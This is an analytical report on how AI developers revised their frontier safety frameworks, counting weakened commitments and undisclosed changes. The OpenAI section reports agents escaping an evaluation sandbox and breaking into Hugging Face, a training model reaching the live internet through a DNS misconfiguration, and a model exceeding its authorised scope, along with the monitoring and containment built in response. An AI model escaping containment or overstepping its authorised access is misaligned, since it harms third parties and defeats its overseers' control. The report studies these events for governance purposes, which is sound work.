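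An internal forecast from 2024 would help to settle the matter. If Anthropic expected at the time that its deployment safeguards would be late for the next model, the narrower pause looks like a way to avoid an expected delay. It would also help to know whether Anthropic has ever relied on interim measures and how strong they were. The policy requires management to share any plan to use such measures with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so there should be a record if Anthropic has used them.

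### The competitor clause

A footnote in version 1.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this with a broader competitor clause. The clause applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasons that its own models would then add little to the total danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it does so, it promises to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

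A commercial rival can now trigger the clause as easily as a rogue state can, and the catastrophe no longer has to be imminent. The clause also now calls for lobbying one government rather than consulting with governments. Anthropic mentions none of these changes in the changelog.

The older footnote did have a gap. It did not cover careless companies, which were always a more likely problem than a rogue state with a frontier model, and the policy might have failed the first time that problem arose. But Anthropic already had careless rivals in 2023, and it published no new evidence about them to show that the change reflected learning. Every developer can also make Anthropic's argument that it adds only a little to a large risk created by others, and if they all act on it, they will all lower their safeguards.

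In its defence, Anthropic has not used the clause as an excuse. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it gave reasons that did not involve competitors.

### Defining the next level in advance

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on up the scale. It would therefore have to write the rules for each level before it had a model that those rules could restrict.

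Anthropic openly dropped the promise in the changelog for version 2.1, in March 2025. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that defining evaluations level by level would therefore add needless complexity. It replaced the promise with the general commitment to re-examine the thresholds at each upgrade. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two.

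The change attracted little attention until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise by treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust.

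Obsolete later updated the article to note that Anthropic had discussed the dropped promise in a document linked from its version history, although the history itself did not highlight it. The history's entry for version 2.1 describes the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The update also included Anthropic's objection that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

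Lovely was right about the tests, and the safeguards were incomplete as well. For the new weapons threshold, Anthropic wrote that it expected to require ASL-4 and would explain in a future update what that involved. It did promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it, but the 2023 promise would have required it to do so one level earlier.

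Anthropic's explanation accounts for giving up the single ladder of levels, but not for giving up the promise to publish tests in advance. A model may well be far better at biology than at AI research, and Anthropic could have learned that a single ladder handles this badly. But it could still have published tests in advance for each separate threshold. Another reading is that Anthropic loosened the policy because this work was hard and Opus 4 was nearly ready. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, so it must have had some idea of what would show that a model did need it. If Anthropic wrote that down before it tested Opus 4, it kept the useful part of the old promise in private, and the dated document would prove it.

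### Which insiders count

Version 2.2, the last and shortest revision of this period, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote and published a redline.

The footnote limits how far the ASL-3 security standard protects against Anthropic's own staff. In version 2.1, Anthropic undertook to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 it undertakes to mitigate "basic" insider risk, meaning the risk from people who have no access to the systems that process model weights. The standard stopped covering two groups:

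- employees who have access to those systems, or can request it for a limited time, even if they act alone or for a criminal gang;
- insiders working for a state who are not highly sophisticated.

The second exclusion changed less than it seems to, because the main text of version 2.1 had already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including those that work by compromising insiders. The first exclusion was new and covers the employees best placed to steal a model.

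Anthropic based its reasons on the threats it was concerned about. In biology, the danger it associates with ASL-3 is that large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft, so the "relatively small number" of employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried that the models would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

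This argument is about danger, so it is the right kind by the test applied to the Clean Air Act, but it has weak points. If a single employee put the weights online, everyone would have an unguarded model, which Anthropic could not patch as it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how many people can request access. The standard still covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but an obvious way for them to steal a model is to bribe or trick someone the standard no longer covers. If theft hardly matters for models that automate research, it is odd that the policy still requires the ASL-3 security standard for them.

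One innocent explanation for the timing is that a company about to apply a standard for the first time reads it line by line and finds requirements that make no sense. Anthropic also adopted these safeguards before it strictly had to. In its report on the activation, it explains that after a previous launch it had decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly, whether or not it had found this to be necessary. A company trying to do as little as possible would be unlikely to volunteer for this. But because of that decision, Anthropic almost certainly knew when it amended the footnote that it would soon have to meet the standard, which it expected to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees.

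It would be most useful to know how secure Anthropic was on 13 May 2025, the day before the change. The policy requires a Safeguards Report, which explains how Anthropic meets each standard and goes to the board and the Trust. If the controls that day satisfied the old footnote, the amendment corrected a badly drafted rule and made no difference to whether Opus 4 could be released. If they did not, Anthropic lowered the standard to the level it had reached, even if its argument about jailbreaks was sound.

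## What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind change in 2025, and how have the new rules held up?

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the Beta. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025, and again in April 2026. OpenAI has since had to apply its new rules in practice. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. In September, it concluded that its newest model had reached the framework's highest threshold.

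### OpenAI's twelve changes

OpenAI gave four reasons for revising its Preparedness Framework. Until then it had considered its models safe to release because they were too weak to cause severe harm, and it expected that to change soon. It was releasing models more often, so it needed tests it could automate. More companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking with them. It also believed that a year of practice had taught it which risks to put first. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the result as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

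Most of the twelve items in the changelog are additions or clarifications. OpenAI specified the safeguards each kind of risk requires and introduced two internal documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report, which it modelled on Anthropic's. It also openly dropped some things, such as its safety drills, which it replaced with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

One change is good evidence of learning, because OpenAI identified a method that didn't work and replaced it with a more demanding one. Under the Beta, OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and got the second rating by rerunning the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. In version 2, it calls this approach "flawed". The changelog doesn't explain why, but a model that refuses every test question gets a low score even if a well-known jailbreak would make it answer. OpenAI now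 has to list the ways a harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and decide how well each safeguard must perform.

It is harder to say whether the simplified risk levels reflect learning or shifting goalposts. The Beta had four levels, and OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. That may be true inside the company, but outsiders could use the lower levels as an early warning, since OpenAI had promised in the Beta to indicate each model's current level. Under version 2, they learn only whether a model is High. OpenAI still promises to publish its test results for major releases, so a specialist can recover some of the lost information.

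Zhu counts 42 material changes in this revision. Thirty weakened or removed a commitment, two strengthened one, and ten were new. OpenAI fully identified 18 of the 42, mentioned the general topic of another 14, and left out ten. At the time, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

### Persuasion leaves the list

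OpenAI announced the change that drew the most attention, the removal of persuasion from its tracked risks in version 2. Persuasion means a model's power to change what people believe and do, and the Beta had tracked it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

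OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe, for example by killing thousands of people;
- nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with older tools;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

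OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. The third and fifth are the most likely, since a campaign that swings an election may kill nobody and propaganda usually works slowly. But OpenAI wrote the criteria, partly modeled on Meta's framework, in the same revision that applied them, so they can't independently support the decision.

Another reason OpenAI gave was that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. It pointed to its support for state laws on labelling AI-generated content and its own ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Mowshowitz accepted part of this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, but objected that the Beta's Critical threshold described a power of persuasion that no social response could handle. By his account, even the High threshold meant roughly the skill of someone able to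 change a whole country. He also argued that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track such risks long before they become problems.

The objection is strong. OpenAI's reason concerns who should deal with ordinary political manipulation, which was never the main concern of the upper thresholds. A better defence would have been that nobody knows how to test for extreme persuasion. OpenAI could then have put persuasion in the "Research Categories" it introduced in version 2 for risks that it could not yet measure and would study without attaching full safeguards. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

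OpenAI brought manipulation back a year later in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four categories of systemic risk. The framework also uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. It has set no capability tiers for manipulation, so there is no threshold that could delay a model.

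### Two changes missing from the changelog

OpenAI added a footnote about derived models without mentioning it. Developers often make a new model from an existing one, for example by training it further on a narrow task (fine-tuning), teaching a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), or storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run (quantisation). In the footnote, OpenAI states that if the original model did not reach High, a model derived from it will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening.

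The footnote makes sense in many cases as a way to save effort. Quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse, and repeating every laboratory study for a compressed copy would waste the time of scarce experts. Fine-tuning, however, is meant to make a model better at something. If a model is just below the threshold and a company fine-tunes it on biology, testing is the surest way to find out whether the new version has crossed it. The footnote would be much safer if OpenAI limited it to changes that rarely add abilities, or to models that had been well below the threshold.

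The second omission concerns external testing. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that others could test them in greater depth. Under version 2, it works with independent testers only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The clause on testing no longer mentions governments. None of the changelog's twelve items covers this change, and Zhu found nothing about it in the announcement.

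OpenAI may have kept giving outside testers the same access in practice. It also had reasons to avoid an open-ended promise, because few outside groups could test frontier models well in 2025 and more frequent releases would have stretched them further. But those reasons would justify a narrower promise, such as access for at least one government institute before each major release, and OpenAI instead kept the whole decision for itself. This matters more than most of the other weakenings because outside testers could have told the public whether the remaining rules were working.

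### From "High" to "Critical"

The first model OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI had no definite proof that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI has done this when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence.

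Version 2 does not require such caution. It lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below High if the automated tests stay under their warning levels, and ask for more research if the group is unsure. OpenAI was therefore stricter than its rules required, to its own disadvantage, much as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4. The precaution also made the threshold usable. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it, so a company that waited for proof from such tests would never apply the safeguards.

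The Critical threshold was a harder test because OpenAI had not finished the rules for it. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the appendix to version 2 gives examples of safeguards only for High models. A separate passage requires Critical safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it needed those safeguards.

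That plan became outdated in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company began releasing it to selected customers.

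OpenAI paused while it was still unsure about Astra, which is earlier than the strictest reading of its rule required and what one would hope for from a company that takes a pause commitment seriously. It is less clear whether it paused enough, because the text gives no exceptions to "halt further development" and OpenAI stopped one kind of training and postponed one run. If it had specified a Critical standard by 28 August, it was entitled to resume. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so some such standard existed four days later.

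But that standard was in a web post, and the framework still had none. OpenAI's framework has version numbers and a changelog, which let readers track changes to it. If OpenAI later weakens its requirements for a Critical model, readers of the framework will have no earlier text to compare. OpenAI had also said only that it expected to update the framework, so it broke no promise by designating Astra before doing so.

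OpenAI has already applied the Critical label again. On 5 November it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it designed to find security flaws and show how attackers could use them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's figures, which say the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used by many of the world's servers. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers in its programme for security professionals.

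Version 2 allows a release like this because one of the safety arguments it permits is that the people who get access will not misuse the model. The defensive benefits are also real, as Mozilla has begun to fix flaws that OpenAI found in the Firefox browser. But version 2 does not specify how much more customer checking a Critical model needs than a High one.

### The incidents and the pauses

The framework's treatment of autonomous models proved a more serious weakness. In version 2, OpenAI split the Beta's single tracked category for model autonomy. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved two other parts to the Research Categories. One was "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. OpenAI's reason was that its understanding of the threat was not yet mature enough.

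In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was very close to OpenAI's own example. In version 2, OpenAI had warned that models able to get round sandboxing or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it also required protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. But that requirement applied to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is doubtful whether an evaluation counts as deployment.

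Version 2 also lets OpenAI base its case that it is safe from a misaligned model on any one of several arguments, if that argument covers all plausible routes to harm. One of them is that the surrounding system restricts the model's access, so the model cannot reach anything it could damage. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家 of a post OpenAI published on 18 November, the company now says the incident showed that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. It has rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation and keeps its training environments for frontier models off the live internet.

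OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, which closes the gap in monitoring between deployment and testing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident with the new system on. In the replay, the system alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face in the original incident. The replay is weak evidence because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened.

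A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

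None of the written triggers in version 2 clearly called for that halt. When OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, the framework requires it only to check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions count against the view that OpenAI's safety rules are only for show. They were expensive, as is the monitoring, which Constantin estimates requires about 20% more computing. But OpenAI made its most impressive decisions of 2026 at its own discretion, so outsiders can't rely on it to do the same again. It could respond to the next incident with a two-day halt, or none, without breaking any rule.

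OpenAI could fix this in the rewrite it announced in August, but no new version was publicly known by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. That document describes the new containment measures and explains much of what OpenAI learned, but OpenAI has not yet put those lessons into a revised framework. It has already done one part of reflexive governance by naming an assumption, that sandboxes would hold, and explaining what had shown it to be wrong. A new version would show whether OpenAI also accepts the more awkward lesson about its earlier revision, which removed long-range autonomy from the risks that have thresholds.

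A useful sign would be a halt that starts automatically after a certain kind of breach and ends only when OpenAI has met stated conditions. It would also help to see the Critical standard OpenAI was working to on 28 August and compare it with the one in the new framework. If the new standard is at least as strict, OpenAI filled the gap in good faith; otherwise, it set a demanding standard while the public was watching and relaxed it afterwards.

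### Google DeepMind moves in both directions

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 and presented it as a strengthening, which was partly true. The company added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, and said more about models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. But Zhu finds that Google DeepMind weakened or removed 17 commitments, while strengthening seven and adding eight.

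The most telling example is the threshold for models that speed up AI research. Here are its main terms in the two versions:

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | The model "has been used" to do so |
| How much acceleration | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Compared with what | Progress in 2020–2024 | "Historical rates" |

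In its announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, but it is hard to see how this one became sharper. Zhu points out that the "2x" figure was removed. The company could defend removing it, since there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress and the figure was given only as an example ("e.g.").

The other two changes in the table are harder to defend. "Historical rates" has no fixed end date. If AI progress between 2024 and 2027 runs at one and a half times the earlier rate, a company that used those years as its baseline could wait for that rate to double, to three times the earlier one. Removing "can" may matter even more. A threshold is meant to trigger safeguards before the harm occurs, but under the new wording a model reaches this one only after somebody has used it to accelerate research substantially. Google DeepMind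 may have wanted evidence from real use because tests of this ability are unreliable, but it could have kept the original trigger and added that evidence as a second one.

Other changes made duties optional or vaguer. Version 2.0 said Google DeepMind would update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. In version 3.0 the company "may" update it "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind kept its commitment to monitor models after release, but no longer lists what the monitoring draws on. Version 3.0 also replaced the three named councils with the "appropriate governance function". Large companies often reorganise their committees, so a framework that names them soon goes out of date, but Google DeepMind could still have described how independent the decision-makers are and what powers they have.

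By contrast, Version 3.1, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened, which few other revisions in the collection did. Zhu counts ten strengthened commitments, eleven new ones and six weakened ones. Google DeepMind also documented this revision better, listing six changes in the policy itself. Zhu still classes 13 of the 27 material changes as not fully identified, but only three as entirely unmentioned.

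The improvement did not extend to the weakenings. Across the two revisions, Google DeepMind weakened or removed 23 commitments and, by Zhu's stricter count, fully identified none of them. In version 3.1, it fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings, though six weakenings are too few to prove much on their own. Even so, anyone who read only Google DeepMind's own accounts would have known that the framework was growing but had little idea which commitments had been weakened or removed.

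### When companies measure themselves against each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gave themselves more room to take account of what their rivals do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework refer to comparisons with competitors, directly or by implication. Anthropic's clause, which it widened in 2024, is one of the most explicit.

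Competitor clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers often have good reason to use it, because a model's total risk is very hard to estimate, but the choice of baseline matters a lot. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it assesses how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. If a developer instead compares its model with competitors' models, the baseline risk rises every time a competitor releases a dangerous one.

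OpenAI added its clause in version 2 and listed it in the changelog as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". "Clarify" understates the change because, as Williams and colleagues point out, the first version had no such clause. In Hall's three orders of change, the addition comes close to a new goal. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly admit that it is lowering them. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

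These are the most careful conditions in any of the clauses that GovAI quotes, but version 2 also gives OpenAI a way to avoid them. An earlier section lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release. One item is the "baseline risk from other deployments", judged from any public evidence about rivals' safeguards. At this stage, the group doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a competitor's conduct influenced the decision.

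Google DeepMind's change was less direct. According to Williams and colleagues, the company wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in version 3.0, but wrote that some safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also said it might lower a model's security level if the model was no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Zhu treats version 3.0 as the first to let comparisons with competitors inform deployment decisions. The line in version 2.0 does not contradict this, because it concerned whether to adopt the protocols at all.

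The case for such clauses is that a company's strict controls may save nobody if anyone can download an equally capable model for free. A terrorist who wants help making a weapon will use the free model, while the controls cost the company money and annoy legitimate customers, such as biologists whose questions they block. The argument is strongest for security against theft, since there is little point in stealing a model when an equally capable one is free. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice appears to allow companies to make this comparison for security when the other model is open. They also suspect that companies fear losing ground to less careful rivals, although this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

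A company can safely act on this reasoning only if the rival's model has crossed the threshold, the rival's safeguards are weaker, and lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. GovAI doubts that companies can establish the first two conditions. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a competitor can see much less of a model than its maker. Developers also keep some safeguards secret for good reasons, which makes them look less careful than they are.

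The third condition depends on how people would use the models. It fails if attackers who don't know about the unguarded model, or find it hard to run, turn to a famous product whose maker has just relaxed its controls. It also fails if two models with different strengths are more useful together than either is alone. The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control, because each one adds another chance of disaster. If each carries a 1% risk, two carry almost 2%, even if they never interact.

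Even if every company judges its own case correctly, the common standard can still fall. In the faster version of this decline, which GovAI calls a race to the bottom, one careless developer releases a dangerous model and the others lower their safeguards to match. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down less than it seems to. OpenAI could drop from a high standard to one just above the careless company's and still keep its promise, and a third developer could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own.

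The slower version can start without a careless developer. Suppose six companies each consider a 5% rise in total risk too small to matter. If each weakens its safeguards enough to cause one such rise, total risk goes up by about a third. If they then treat that higher level as the new baseline and repeat the process, risk ends up about 80% above where it began, although no company made a change it considered meaningful. The figures are invented, but the mechanism requires only that companies accept small increases and keep updating the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of this effect, which it calls "risk creep".

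Meta's 2025 framework took the logic to its limit by treating a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could have used the other. Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Every mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each of them liable.

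The industry's best reply is that one company's restraint cannot solve a collective problem. Google DeepMind is right that some safeguards work far better when everybody adopts them, and Anthropic promised to press for regulation if it ever used its clause. But if the aim is to raise everyone's standards, a clause should also require a company that has lowered its safeguards to restore them when the rival improves its own or withdraws its model. None of the provisions that GovAI quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind does this. A developer that really meant a reduction as a response to a rival's conduct would lose little by adding an expiry date.

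## What does comparing the versions line by line show?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each weakened commitments without saying so in their changelogs or announcements. Critics tend to pick the worst cases, which don't show how often this happens, so Zhu counted every change to every commitment in twelve revisions by seven developers.

### How the count works

The collected policies form nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in the main study. For five of the other seven, Anthropic published a redline, so readers could already see every edit. METR's *Published company policies* lists the same nine versions of Anthropic's policy, which suggests the collection is complete for at least that company.

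A commitment here is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, from "we must" to "we may". Zhu looked for the counterpart of each old commitment in the newer version, then looked for new commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries, each classified as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or added.

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. To judge strength, Zhu ranks verbs from strongest to weakest, starting with "must" and "will", then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". A developer that replaces "will" with "may" has weakened its commitment even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. If a policy promises tests "including" five methods, dropping one is material, but not if "for example" introduces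 the list. When a developer tightens one part of a commitment and relaxes another, Zhu records a weakening.

The last step is to compare each material change with the developer's own account. Zhu counts a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change is partly announced if the developer names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. It is silent if the developer mentions neither.

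The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It has a strict and a lenient form, which treat partly announced changes differently:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of its 42 material changes in 2025, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict omission rate, which counts the partly announced changes as omissions, is 57% (24 of 42), and the lenient rate, which doesn't, is 24% (10 of 42). The lenient rate suits readers who only want to know which passages to look up, but those who rely on OpenAI's account of the changes to learn whether a promise still holds need the strict rate.

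### What readers of the accounts would have missed

Developers made 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the strict reading, 252 of them (64%) were silent, and on the lenient reading, 118 (30%) were. The difference is 134 changes (34%) that a developer mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
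|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
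| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer says only that it has revised a section, and six commitments in that section changed, the strict count records six silent changes. Zhu repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No similar count exists for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

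Longer explanations did not consistently identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and fully identified only 28 of its 86 changes, while Google DeepMind fully identified 14 of 27 in 358 words about version 3.1. Zhu reports that the strict rate tends to fall as the number of separate items in an account rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58. This is weak evidence, because it covers only eight revisions and unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten. The correlation also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

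A redline records changes more completely than a written summary. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlines, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision missed two of them. Readers of the redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether they tighten or loosen the policy.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before then and 67% in the five after, but the two groups of revisions came mostly from different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind made revisions in both periods, and their rates moved in opposite directions.

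### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver

Zhu found no account of any of xAI's four revisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were assessing xAI for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* when it made one of them. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would score 51%.

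In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may also provide" approved outside testers or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications. Its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues therefore lowered xAI's scores on several criteria, but they did not conclude that xAI had become less careful. A company might have learned that a commitment was badly designed, or improved its practice while simplifying its public text. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without a changelog that gives reasons.

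xAI's numerical thresholds illustrate the difficulty. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded those for cybersecurity when xAI released the model in July 2025. The version published in August no longer contained the thresholds. xAI may have realised that its tests did not indicate real danger, or it may have wanted to remove a limit that its best model had just passed, but it published nothing that would help readers tell which.

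In August xAI kept one numerical limit, the 50% ceiling on dishonesty in the MASK test. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the limit, without comment, with general "acceptance criteria" that contain no number. The new wording resembles that of the European Union's code of practice, so xAI may have been writing for regulators, but it could have satisfied them and still kept its limit. xAI explained away a breach of its own limit and then dropped the limit, which comes close to what Lakatos meant by degenerating.

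Meta announced a change that looks at least as serious. It wrote in its changelog for version 2, published in April 2026, that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The full text changed less than those labels suggest. Under the older version, Meta already had to reduce such a model's risk to moderate levels, which implied that it might release the model afterwards. The newer version requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Zhu codes the change as an announced weakening that also contains some strengthening.

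That entry lets readers find the two passages and judge them. But it doesn't give Meta's reason, so readers can't tell whether Meta had learned that safeguards work better than it expected or simply wanted to release more models. Meta was less open about the rest of the revision, leaving 34 of the 81 material changes out of the changelog. When it replaced version 1.1 in March 2025 without changing the version number, it deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that equal the most capable ones, only those that exceed them.

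Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework shows how a company can mention a change without really disclosing it. In its changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", from which a reader could easily assume that regulators had demanded more frequent reviews. The European Union's code asks for an assessment at least every twelve months, so the explanation is plausible up to a point, but Microsoft could also have met that minimum by keeping its old promise.

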